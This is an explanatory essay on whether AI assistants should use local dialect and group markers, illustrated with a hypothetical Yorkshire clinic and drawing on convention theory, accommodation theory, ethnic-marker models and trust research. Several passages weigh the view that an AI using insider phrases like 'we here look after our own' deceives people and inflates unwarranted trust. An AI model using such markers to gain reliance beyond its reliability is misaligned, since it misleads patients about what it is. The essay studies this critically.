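# Should AI agents adopt local conventions to signal shared norms to humans?

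## Local conventions, group markers and trust

People judge strangers partly by how they talk and behave. A familiar dialect, the right greeting or the expected form of address often leads a listener to assume that the speaker belongs to the same community and follows its rules. Chatbots and robots can now easily produce the same signs, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

A hypothetical clinic in a small Yorkshire town runs an AI assistant that answers patients by text and phone. When a patient asks about tomorrow's blood test, the assistant can tell her in standard English to eat nothing until nine. It can also say this in the town's dialect, "have nowt to eat while nine", where "nowt" means nothing and "while" can mean until. Or it can use the dialect and add phrases such as "we here look after our own". The assistant uses the same model and medical information for all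 three styles, and it is right equally often in each.

### Norms, conventions and markers

A norm is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about acceptable behaviour that members of a group enforce by approval, disapproval or exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives rules against theft and promise-breaking as examples, along with rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. It includes gossip and disapproving body language among the ways people enforce norms.

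A local convention is a way of speaking or acting that is customary in one place or group but could have been different. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of convention in general in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still, arguably, the received view. Lewis started from coordination games, in which both sides do better when they act on the same rule, so neither gains by misstating its own. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same place and 0 if they don't, and nothing about the restaurants themselves settles which one to choose.

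The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. On this definition, a regularity in how a group handles a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each person must also want everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does, and would have to want the same for some alternative regularity if nearly everyone followed that instead. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States is a standard example.

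Not every custom solves a coordination problem. The philosopher Wayne Davis gives fashion as a counterexample, since people don't usually care how others dress. The clinic's dialect includes both kinds of custom. Whether "while" means "until" is a coordination matter, because a patient who misunderstands it can eat when they should be fasting. The choice between "nowt" and "nothing" is closer to fashion, because everybody in town understands both.

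Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach or distrust someone who departs from what everybody expects and prefers. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, replied that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in theory keep up a convention without anyone enforcing it. Conventions and norms coincide most often in etiquette. Calling an older patient "Mrs Hartley" and not "Susan" is arbitrary, but the wrong choice can still give offence.

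A marker is an easily observed trait, such as dialect or dress, from which people infer a person's group and the norms that person follows. The University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* defines an accent as a distinct pronunciation and a dialect as a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary; both are associated with a region or a social group. Montgomery, in the lectures *accent and dialect*, allows "dialect" to cover pronunciation as well. A sociolect is a variety associated with a social group, such as African American English. The clinic's text messages can carry dialect but no accent, while its telephone voice could carry both. The dispute depends on the idea that markers can carry information about norms, which McElreath, Boyd and Richerson proposed for human groups in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003).

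### Three things a convention can do

Knowing local conventions can prevent misunderstandings. If a patient texts that she had "nowt to eat while nine", she means she ate nothing until nine, and an assistant that knows only standard English may record the wrong fasting time. Understanding dialect usually helps more than using it, since most patients understand standard English well enough.

Adopting a local convention can also be a way of following a local rule. Suppose people in the town expect a greeting and a question about how they are before anyone gets down to business. The assistant can do this without using dialect or implying anything about where it comes from. A doctor newly arrived from another country would do the same, and nobody would take her for a local.

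A local convention can also mark the speaker as a member of the group. "We here look after our own" doesn't make the fasting instruction clearer, and politeness doesn't require it. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) gives a human example from the life of Howard Giles, a communication scholar who moved from Britain to the United States. When British relatives quizzed him about American entertainment, he shifted towards an American way of speaking. Beyond his actual answer, the shift was meant to convey that he was now a full American rather than a recent immigrant.

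A single sentence often serves several of these functions at once. Dialect invites the listener to guess the speaker's background even when the sentence doesn't include "we". The functions can also conflict. Giles and Ogay cite Woolard's 1989 report of a norm in Spain that people should speak Catalan only with other Catalans. Castilian speakers who attempted Catalan often got a reply in Castilian. For an outsider, "follow the local conventions" was therefore two incompatible instructions, to speak the local language and to obey the norm that reserved it for Catalans.

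### How people adjust their speech to one another

Giles began in the early 1970s by studying accents and bilingual speakers who switch languages mid-conversation. This work grew into communication accommodation theory, a framework for predicting when people adjust their speech and manner to one another and how listeners respond. Its central concept, convergence, means becoming more like the other person in features such as accent, speaking speed, vocabulary and gesture. Divergence means accentuating the differences, and maintenance means carrying on as before.

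Divergence is easiest to see when somebody provokes it. *Communication, context, and consequence*, by Giles, Coupland and Coupland, describes an experiment that Bourhis and Giles published in 1977 with people who were learning Welsh in a language laboratory and cared about being Welsh. A very English-sounding speaker asked them survey questions in English, and at one point challenged them for learning a "dying language with a dismal future". They replied in broader Welsh accents than they used for a neutral question, and some added Welsh words. One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

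People usually converge to gain approval. They tend to like those who resemble them, and a shared style also makes the other person easier to understand and predict. Giles and his co-authors cite a study by Buller and Aune in which a man addressed people either at their own rate of speech or at a different one. Those whose rate he matched judged him as closer to them and were more likely to agree when he asked them to volunteer help, though his speaking rate had no bearing on whether the request was a good one.

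Listeners do not always welcome convergence, however, and much of their reaction depends on the motive they attribute to it. According to Giles and Ogay, they weigh how well the speaker commands the language, how much effort the adjustment took, and what outside pressure the speaker was under. People of lower status may find it condescending when someone of higher status adopts their speech, but they may also be delighted. After Japan's defeat in the Pacific War, for example, Emperor Hirohito toured the countryside speaking in a gentle, informal style, and his subjects took it as a sign of comradeship and shared hardship.

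The same way of speaking can please some listeners and offend others. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents regardless of how capable the residents were. Those who managed well on their own found it demeaning and irritating, while frailer residents found it nurturing. Even a perfect imitation of local speech can fail to signal closeness. Giles and Bourhis found that black West Indian immigrants in a British city believed they were converging on white local speech, and listeners could not tell the two groups' speech apart. Yet the white residents heard the immigrants as moving away from them, towards a working-class dialect that the white residents were trying to lose. At the clinic, in a town where teachers spent decades correcting "while" to "until", some patients could similarly hear the assistant's dialect as respectful and others as mocking.

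Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, apply the theory to machines and distinguish customisation, in which the user chooses the style, from personalisation, in which the system adapts to the user's characteristics without the user knowing. A clinic customises if it lets patients choose a dialect from a menu, and personalises if it guesses the dialect from their postcode. They also cite an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which people rated robots that over-adjusted more favourably than robots that under-adjusted, and suggest that over-adjusting may at least imply effort. That inference looks shaky for a language model, because dialect takes the clinic's assistant no more effort than standard English does. A patient who credits it with having tried is applying a rule of thumb that works for people but has little basis here.

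### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Most experiments measure trust as an attitude, a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is behavior, which researchers measure by how often the person accepts the system's advice. Trust and reliance don't always go together. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because the experts knew more but were socially harder to approach. A friendly local manner might therefore increase reliance without changing trust.

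Neither quantity measures whether people depend on a system in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. They point out that someone may put high trust in a system that aligns with them without having properly assessed its advice. Presentation that looks like evidence can have the same effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work in which citations raised trust although the support behind them was weak.

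*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports the view, widely accepted among philosophers, that trust is reliance plus some further factor, and holds that trusting or distrusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. A patient who relies on a thermometer is annoyed if it turns out to be faulty, but she doesn't feel betrayed. She may come to trust a machine, rather than just rely on it, if she anthropomorphizes it, which means attributing to it human traits such as feelings, consciousness or membership of a community. An agent that says "we here" plainly encourages this by implying that it belongs to the community. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) build anthropomorphism into their definition of AI as any automation that its user credits with intent. They suggest that without that attribution, the user's attitude may count only as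 reliance.

Their paper also gives the most useful definition of warranted trust. Trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user's trust is warranted if it is caused by this trustworthiness, so that changing the system's capability would change how much the user trusts it. Trust is unwarranted, for example, when a user believes a model's predictions because the interface looks good. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a large budget pays for both, but making the model worse would not change this user's trust. They mention a case in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy.

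The following numbers for the clinic are also invented. Suppose the assistant answers 90 of every 100 questions correctly in any style, and patients cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They say they trust the dialect version more, and they accept 90% of its answers, compared with 60% of those in standard English.

| Style of reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
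|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 54 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Town dialect | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Patients now trust and rely on the assistant more, though its reliability hasn't changed. The dialect may even do good here, since patients follow 27 more right answers and only three more wrong ones. But if an assistant that is right only 60 times in 100 used the same dialect, and patients responded to the style as before, they would again accept 30 more answers, and 12 of those would be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues propose a similar test, in which researchers measure trust, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. If the patients' trust doesn't change, it was unwarranted, even in the assistant that is right 90 times in 100.

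However, whether trust is warranted depends on the contract. A patient who sees the assistant use "while" correctly has some evidence that it will understand her when she uses the word. Her trust that it will do so is warranted, because that trust ought to fall if the assistant lost its command of the dialect. She would be mistaken to extend it to a different contract, such as getting the dose right or keeping her questions from her employer. It is unclear whether real people behave like these invented patients, since experiments on trust give mixed results. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) also found low statistical power and poor generalisability in research on culture and robots.

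There are three views on what such a clinic should do. The first is that AI agents should adopt local conventions, including group markers, because these help people understand the agents and see which norms they follow. The second is that a machine displaying a group's markers deceives people about what it is and which norms bind it. The third is that the assistant should keep the town's manners but stop saying "we". Their proponents disagree about whether markers raise trust at all, whether an AI's local style predicts its conduct, and whether disclosure (telling people they are dealing with an AI) removes the deception.

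## How markers come to signal shared norms among people

The word "nowt" has no inherent connection to any rule of conduct, so a listener can infer from it how the speaker is likely to behave only if something has linked the two. McElreath and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a link could arise among people. The model also helps determine when listeners should believe a marker. People have no reason to fake one if they only want to follow the same rule as the person they meet, but they have a good reason if the marker brings them favours.

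### Hidden rules and visible markers

The model contains several large groups of people. In each period everyone meets one other member of their own group, and each person follows one of two rules, called 1 and 0. Suppose people in one town take a dinner invitation for seven o'clock to mean seven, and people in the next town take it to mean half past. Either rule works if host and guest share it. The table gives the payoff to the person in the row.

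| | Other person follows rule 1 | Other person follows rule 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows rule 1 | 1 + δ | 1 |
| Follows rule 0 | 1 | 1 + δ |

The positive number δ (delta) measures how much better a meeting goes when both people follow the same rule. Neither rule is better in itself, so this is a coordination game.

People can't see one another's norms before they meet. McElreath and colleagues think this is realistic, because a community has many norms, people hold many of them unconsciously, and some come up only a few times in a lifetime. Someone who moves to a new village can ask about some of the norms but will still break others by mistake.

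People can see each other's markers, which also come in two versions, such as "nowt" and "nothing", and they tend to seek out partners who share their own version. The parameter e measures how much chance decides who meets whom. At e = 1 people meet at random, and at e = 0 they meet only people with the same marker.

Finally, the chance that others copy a person's rule and marker is proportional to that person's payoff divided by the group's average, so combinations with above-average payoffs spread.

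Let p₁ be the share of a group that follows rule 1, p₀ the share that follows rule 0, and q₁ the share that displays marker 1. The covariance D measures how far rule and marker go together. It is the share of people who have both rule 1 and marker 1, minus p₁q₁, the share that chance alone would produce. If D is zero, knowing a person's marker is no help in guessing the rule. U and V are the variances of rule and marker, p₁p₀ and q₁(1 − q₁), and the correlation R = D/√(UV) puts the association on a scale from −1 to 1. In each round of meeting and imitation, the share of people who follow rule 1 changes by

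Δp₁ = δU(p₁ − p₀)[1 − (1 − e)R²]

The term p₁ − p₀ is positive when rule 1 has the majority, so the more common rule spreads because its followers meet more people who share it. The term in square brackets reduces this advantage when markers work well, since the minority can then find one another. If δ = 0.1 and 60% of the group follow rule 1, the majority gains about half a percentage point per round when rule and marker are uncorrelated, but only about a fifth of a point when R² = 0.8 and e = 0.3.

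The share of people who display marker 1 changes too. When D is small, the change is

Δq₁ ≈ 2δD(p₁ − p₀)(1 − e/2)

A marker brings no benefit by itself. It spreads if the people who display it tend to follow the majority's rule, and it doesn't spread if displaying it is unrelated to which rule people follow.

### How migration creates the link

Imitation can't make a marker informative, then, until there is some covariance for it to work on. Migration supplies this. In each period a share m of every group leaves, and people from neighbouring groups take their place. This makes the groups more alike, as one would expect, but it also changes the covariance inside each group. For small m,

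ΔD ≈ m[D̄ − D + (p₁ − p̄₁)(q₁ − q̄₁)]

where a bar means the average among the neighbouring groups that supply the migrants. The last product differs from zero whenever a group differs from its neighbours in both rules and markers, even if the marker predicts nothing inside any single group.

McElreath and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that mix completely. In one group 90% of people have rule 1 and 90% have marker 1. In the other, both figures are 10%. Neither group has any covariance to begin with. Efferson and Lalive, in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*, work out the head counts for two groups of 100:

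| | First town | Second town | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, marker 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Rule 1, marker 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Rule 0, marker 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Rule 0, marker 0 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

Before the towns mix, the marker is useless in both. Nine in ten people in the first town follow rule 1 whether they say "nowt" or "nothing", so a listener there does best to always assume rule 1. After the towns mix, that assumption is right only half the time, and the marker becomes useful. The rule and marker match for 164 of the 200 people, so a listener who goes by the marker is right 82% of the time. The covariance between rule and marker has risen from 0 to 0.16, where 0.25 would be a perfect link.

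Ordinary migration is much slower, so it gives imitation only a weak association between rules and markers to build on. In one simulation, 55% of the first group and 45% of the second begin with rule 1, while 80% and 70% begin with marker 0. If 2.5% of each group migrates per period, the first round creates a covariance between rule and marker of only about −0.00025. It is negative because rule 1 and marker 0 are both more common in the first group, so they begin to go together. People with the most common combinations then meet others like themselves slightly more often, earn slightly more and attract more imitators. The groups become more different, and the next migrants add more covariance. In the end each group has its own prevalent rule and marker, although both started with the same majority marker.

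### When no marker forms

People sometimes learn a rule from one person and a way of talking from another. A boy might get his dialect from his friends and his idea of punctuality from his mother. McElreath and colleagues call this recombination, and it removes covariance between markers and behaviour at a rate proportional to how often it happens. If it happens too often, it breaks the link faster than migration and imitation can build it. Markers also fail to form if people meet too often at random, because displaying the right marker then gains them little. In both cases, two towns can keep their different rules indefinitely, but a stranger's accent gives no clue to which rule he follows. Very heavy migration also eliminates the difference in rules. In the simulations, markers never became stable without a stable difference in behaviour.

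The rule behind a marker doesn't have to be good. Marked groups still formed regularly when the modellers changed the payoffs to make one rule better than the other. They conclude that any rule a group can sustain may acquire a marker, whatever its effect on welfare. This would include silly rules, which are enforced norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A listener may therefore learn from a stranger's accent which rules the stranger follows, but not whether those rules are good.

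Markers should also be most informative near borders. In a simulated ring of ten groups, people's markers correlated substantially with the rules they followed in the groups between two cultural areas. Deep inside either area there was little or no correlation, because nearly everyone there followed the same rule.

McElreath and colleagues accept that the process they model is unlikely to work unless people acquire at least some norms and markers together and keep them for much of their lives. People who grow up in a town usually acquire both together, but whether training does the same for a machine is a separate question. The model also assumes groups large enough for chance effects to average out. When Nathan Rollins rebuilt it as a simulation of individual agents, he needed at least 1,000 agents per group to reproduce the results accurately. In a village of 200, chance could easily affect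 the outcome.

### Honest markers and false ones

Suppose a man who thinks "seven" means half past seven starts saying "nowt" so that the punctual town will accept him. He then meets punctual people more often, arrives late for their dinners, and earns 1 instead of the 1 + δ he would have earned among people like himself. Each time the false marker works, he loses δ, and so do his hosts. Both sides do best when both display their rule honestly, so imitation spreads honest combinations of marker and rule. Nobody has to enforce honest use of the marker, and it can be as easy to display as a word.

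McElreath and colleagues argue that altruism can't explain why ethnic markers persist, although many social scientists have thought that markers last because they let people direct help towards their own group. Suppose that people who say "nowt" help others who say it, and that each act of help takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient. When two of them meet, each helps the other and ends up with 2. Someone who says "nowt" but never helps ends up with 3. Cheats therefore do better than helpers and attract more imitators, until the marker no longer predicts help. Altruism can survive on other cues, such as kinship or past behaviour, which a cheat can't acquire just by changing how he talks.

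An accent is stronger evidence of shared norms when people have less to gain by faking it. It is decent evidence that a guest will understand an invitation as the host meant it, because a guest gains nothing by misunderstanding. It is much weaker evidence that she will repay a loan, since a swindler would benefit from faking the same accent.

### How punishment makes cooperation a matter of coordination

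But people do cooperate within marked groups, and McElreath and colleagues explain this by punishment. The helping example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Refusing leaves a person 1 better off whatever the other person does. Suppose one town imposes a fine of 4 on anyone who refuses to help. A person there who helps a helper still gets 2, while a person who refuses to help a helper gets 3 minus 4, or −1. In a neighbouring town where nobody helps and nobody is fined, a person who refuses gets 0 and a person who helps gets −1.

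The best choice now depends on the local rule, as it does with dinner times. A cheat who fakes the first town's accent and then refuses to help gets −1, when he could have had 0 at home. A fine of 2 would be too small to deter him. It would make helping the better choice inside the town, but he would still get 1 by cheating, more than he would get at home.

In this account, the marker lets people choose partners who live under the same enforced rule, but punishment sustains the cooperation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, and if punishing leaves them worse off, others can cooperate without punishing and do better than the punishers. The community also has to be able to reach the offender. A swindler who leaves town the next morning never pays the fine, so an accent should count for less in someone whom nobody can find again.

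### Models in which tags do support cooperation

Some simulations appear to contradict the argument about altruism. In them, an arbitrary trait called a tag guides cooperation. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, gave each of 100 simulated agents a tolerance and a tag between 0 and 1. An agent helped another if the difference between their tags was no larger than its own tolerance. Helping lowered the agent's score by 0.1 and raised the other's by 1. Agents had no memory of earlier meetings. Those with higher scores left more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance apart from occasional mutations. With three opportunities to help per generation, agents helped 73.6% of the time, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations.

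This result depended on the settings. The helping rate was only 4.3% with two opportunities to help per generation, and 2.2% when helping reduced the helper's fitness by 0.6. Cooperation also broke down from time to time, when an agent with a common tag and an unusually low tolerance received help from many others but gave it to few. Its descendants therefore multiplied, and the helping rate fell. Helping recovered once those descendants, who shared a tag, had become the new majority.

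The model's crucial assumption is that tolerance can't fall below zero. The difference between two identical tags is zero, so even the least tolerant agent has to help its exact match. This means there can be no cheats who display the marker but help nobody. Roberts and Sherratt objected that if agents with identical tags could choose whether to help each other, the tag would stop being a reliable guide to behaviour. In their reply, *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002), Riolo and colleagues agreed that their agents always help an identical match.

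Hammond and Axelrod's 2006 model allows cheats. Its agents live on a grid, carry one of four tags and play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They can help everyone, nobody, only agents with their own tag, or only agents with a different one. About three-quarters of them ended up helping only agents with their own tag. Location protects these helpers because offspring settle next to their parents. Neighbours who share a tag are therefore often relatives who share a strategy, and the descendants of a cheat mostly meet other cheats. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from this model and found that cooperation rose. Hammond and Axelrod's findings were also sensitive to their assumptions about geography. Most of the cooperation probably came from the grid, with the tags contributing rather little.

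Neither model, then, gives much reason to expect a marker that anyone can adopt to guarantee help from strangers.

### Laboratory experiments

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested whether meaningless markers become informative when people play a coordination game. They split ten players into two pools of five. Each player chose action A or B and earned points for matching a partner. In the first pool, a match on A earned 41 points and a match on B earned 21. In the second pool, B earned more by the same margin. A mismatch earned 1 point in either pool. In each of 80 rounds, one player from each pool swapped places. Players knew about the swaps but not who had moved, so they could never be sure which pool they were in.

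Players also chose a triangle or a circle to display. The shape had no direct effect on their points. They could then ask for a partner with the same shape, or accept anyone from their pool. Players kept their chosen shape in one version of the experiment but received a random one in the control version, so that shapes there could not come to mean anything.

When players kept their shapes, the link between shape and action was weak at first and grew stronger over the session. In the last five rounds, 87% of players asked for a partner with their own shape, compared with about half in the control version. They also earned more, averaging 27.5 points per round against 20.8. From one round to the next, players usually kept both their action and their shape or changed both together, which is the kind of bundling the 2003 model relies on. This tendency was strongest after a round that earned them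 the high payoff.

To test whether players simply liked others who resembled them, the experimenters ran a second set of sessions in which players had to give up 1 point for a same-shape partner. In the version where shapes could come to predict behaviour, 55 to 60% of players still asked for such a partner in the later rounds. Only 15 to 25% did so in two other versions. In one of these, A and B earned the same in both pools and everyone soon settled on A, so shapes could not help predict a partner's choice. In the other, players had to keep their first shape throughout, so a player who moved to the other pool could change her behaviour but not her shape. Efferson and colleagues liken these fixed shapes to traits such as race, from which people generalise very readily. In the experiment, a fixed shape did not become a better guide to behaviour over time.

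This is good evidence that people can make an arbitrary marker useful, and that they largely stop using it when it isn't. It doesn't show that markers stay useful when people cheat, because the payoffs gave nobody a reason to deceive.

People don't always come to rely on markers, even in coordination games. In the experiment in Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022), *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, people played a coordination game with visible markers. In almost every session, they disregarded the markers and settled on one convention for everybody. So did the players who earned the same from either option. Different labels don't seem to be enough to give people different norms. Something else has to keep the groups' behaviour different, such as different circumstances or a separate history.

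### Evidence from outside the laboratory

*Testing Theories about Ethnic Markers*, a Danish study by Ejstrup, Høgh-Olesen and colleagues, compared coordination with cooperation directly. In it, 4,603 people listened online to recordings of four strangers, two with the listener's local accent and two without. Listeners then imagined playing three games with each speaker. One measured how much money they would give away, one whether they would trust the speaker with money, and one whether they expected the two of them to make matching choices.

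Listeners were more confident that they could coordinate with the local speakers. The effect was strong for speakers from the listener's own city and weakened with distance. But listeners were no more generous towards local speakers or trusting of them. This is close to what the 2003 model predicts, and it counts against the idea that a local accent makes people trust a stranger in general. The games were hypothetical, so people risking their own money might choose differently.

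Evidence from traditional ethnic groups is less consistent. In southwestern Madagascar, people from three ethnic groups could reliably identify strangers' ethnicity from photographs, but they didn't prefer their own group when choosing partners for an imagined job. They also signalled their ethnicity less in the marketplace, where the groups meet and trade. This fits poorly with a model in which contact between groups makes markers useful. But the three groups differ little in culture, so their markers may date from a time when they differed more.

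McElreath and colleagues ran simulations that suggest ethnic differences are stronger at borders than in the interior of a group's territory. They cite Hodder's study of the Lake Baringo region in Kenya, which seems to fit, but they judge its data inadequate for a test. They propose comparing the borders of a large group such as the Kikuyu, who live next to many different peoples, with the interior of its territory.

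### How well people detect faked accents

When people use a marker to decide whom to help, as well as to understand each other, it matters how easily outsiders can imitate it. Few adults can convincingly change their accent, which makes it harder to fake than a hat that anyone can buy. Cohen's *The evolution of tag-based cooperation in humans* (2012) examines the case that accent is a reliable enough marker to support cooperation.

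Goodman, Caines and Foley (2023), in *Shibboleth*, simulated a contest between listeners and mimics. The title comes from the biblical story in which the Gileadites killed fugitives who could not pronounce that word. In the basic model, a mimic who passed received help that left the listener worse off, and a mimic who failed received a penalty. The quality of mimicry and detection was a better predictor of which way of speaking took over the population than the size of the penalty was. If that is right, good listeners protect a group better than harsh punishment of impostors does.

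Listeners are moderately good at detecting fake accents. In *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recorded speakers of seven accents from Britain and Ireland, including Belfast, Glasgow, Essex and received pronunciation, the standard British accent. They then had the same volunteers imitate one another's accents and picked the imitations they found most convincing. Listeners heard clips about two seconds long and judged whether each speaker was faking, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right in 62% of 12,290 answers. The researchers estimated success rates of 62 to 73% for people who spoke one of the seven accents themselves, most of whom judged only their own accent, and 56 to 65% for everyone else.

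Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test with 2,033 people, who gave 28,100 answers. Most participants with a known location were in the United States. People who spoke none of the seven accents did little better than chance, with an estimated success rate of 50 to 57%, compared with 64 to 71% for people who spoke one of them. Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow did best, while speakers of received pronunciation did no better than outsiders.

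The researchers suggest that history explains the pattern. Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow have had long periods of tension with outsiders, particularly with south-east England, so people there had more reason to care who was really local. This is plausible but far from established. The follow-up had only 28 listeners from Belfast, 34 from Glasgow and 42 from Dublin. A simpler explanation is that most people in Britain hear received pronunciation constantly, so its native speakers may know little about it that other listeners don't. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with some of the accents may have affected their first results.

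Accent would be a poor security check even at the better success rates. Suppose local listeners are right two times in three about genuine and faked accents alike, and 6 speakers in every 100 are faking. The listeners would catch four of the six fakers, but they would also wrongly suspect about 31 of the 94 genuine locals. The mimics in these experiments were ordinary volunteers with at most two attempts at each sentence, so a practised impostor would presumably fool more people.

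Longer speech samples seem to make detection easier. Goodman and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Hoskin and Foulkes on the language tests that some countries use to check where asylum seekers come from. In that work, Syrian listeners correctly judged whether a speaker was authentic about 90 to 100% of the time. Non-Syrians, including trained linguists, correctly rejected about 85 to 88% of false speakers.

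## The case for AI agents following local conventions

A person's dialect can be a clue to their rules because most people learn both in the same place. The strongest arguments for having an AI system follow local conventions start from what it needs to work among people who have many rules, some of them arbitrary. These arguments apply even though an AI system doesn't grow up in a particular place.

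### Predictability, default styles and exclusion

People use one another's habits to interpret what is going on. If everybody in the clinic's town begins a call with a greeting, a caller who skips it is probably upset or in a hurry. An assistant that always skips the greeting gives patients the false impression that something is wrong, so it is easier to deal with if it follows the custom. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes social life as largely a matter of predicting what others will say and do, and responding in ways that fit. More is at stake when AI agents take over whole jobs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents in formerly human roles, such as driving or remote work, may strain and eventually break the norms that people maintain.

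The next argument is about fairness. An assistant has to address people somehow, so a developer who ignores local conventions still gives it a style, usually one that comes from the training data or the developer's own surroundings. Leibo and colleagues point out that smiling at strangers is warm in one society and rude or flirtatious in another. One visitor with foreign manners does little harm, but a model with them could do more, because the same model might answer the phone in every clinic in the country.

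In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) defend a principle that fits this complaint. Under contractualism, people with different values should settle on rules that all of them would endorse after a fair process. One attraction, in their view, is that this stops one party from imposing its outlook on everybody else. The paper is about moral decisions, so applying the principle to greetings extends it. It works fairly well for manners, since nobody in the town agreed to have a machine call them by their first name. It works less well for dialect, because a fair process might end with the patients asking for standard English, so the principle supports consulting the town more than imitating it.

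A default style might also displace local ones. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments by Centola and others in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once that minority passed about 25% of the group. Nobody knows whether chatbots would count towards the 25%. If they do, imitation is risky too, because an assistant that learned its dialect from old texts could keep alive expressions the town has dropped. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for norms in general. A robot that learns how to behave from children's stories written 20 years ago may learn ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion.

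Communities exclude those who ignore their rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note that people often enforce norms by silence or avoidance, without saying which rule the offender broke. AI agents have begun to look for help on public forums, and an agent that offends the regulars may get no answers. Wynn and colleagues built a simulated community whose members share their reasoning only with newcomers who follow a hidden and pointless rule, such as including a certain symbol. Newcomers that followed the rule more often answered more questions correctly, because they got more help.

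### Why groups keep pointless rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching them might sensibly leave out the smoking, but that would break Awá norms. One man makes his arrows much longer than usual, with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

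Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such norms silly rules, though they stress that the rules aren't silly to the people who follow them. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, but obeying a silly rule doesn't. They argue that groups keep silly rules because these rules let members check, easily and often, whether the group still enforces its rules.

In their model, members of a group repeatedly decide whether to stay. In each interaction, two members meet a scofflaw, an outsider who may break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation, and the rest never punish. Punishers pay a small cost c in each interaction to signal that they are punishers, and the scofflaw obeys only if the bystander is one. Under an important rule, the victim gains R if the scofflaw obeys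 and loses R if he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the scofflaw's choice doesn't affect the victim's payoff.

If θ is the share of punishers, an important interaction is worth on average

θR − (1 − θ)R = (2θ − 1)R

to the victim, before signalling costs. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know θ and have to estimate it from the people they meet. A member's belief consists of two numbers, α and β, and she puts the chance that the next bystander is a punisher at α/(α + β). She adds 1 to α whenever she meets a punisher and 1 to β whenever she meets a non-punisher. Leaving pays 0 and is permanent, because someone who has left sees nothing more that could change her mind.

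The density d is the share of interactions that involve a silly rule. These interactions are added to the important ones, so at d = 0.9, members have ten interactions in the time that a group without silly rules has one, and on average one of the ten is important.

Suppose something has shaken a member's confidence, so that her belief is 1.2 to 0.8. She still estimates the share of punishers at 60%, but on so little evidence that meeting one non-punisher would lower her estimate to 40%. In a group with only important rules, she has to risk losing R to learn more. At d = 0.9, she can meet ten people while facing only about one important interaction. If six of them are punishers, her estimate stays at 60% but has more evidence behind it. If only four are, it falls to 43%, and she has good reason to leave.

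Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this when signalling is free. As d approaches 1, a member loses almost nothing by not knowing θ at the start. She can watch 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding, and the expected number of important ones among them is only √(1 − d). That means ten interactions with an expected 0.1 important ones at d = 0.99, and a hundred with 0.01 at d = 0.9999.

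When signalling takes effort or resources, silly rules can do harm as well as good. The study simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting, in three situations.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Members' starting belief | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, firmly held (30 to 20) | More members leave and more groups collapse as the cost rises |
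| False alarm | 60% | 60%, weakly held (1.2 to 0.8) | If signalling is cheap, more groups survive |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, weakly held (1.2 to 0.8) | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner |

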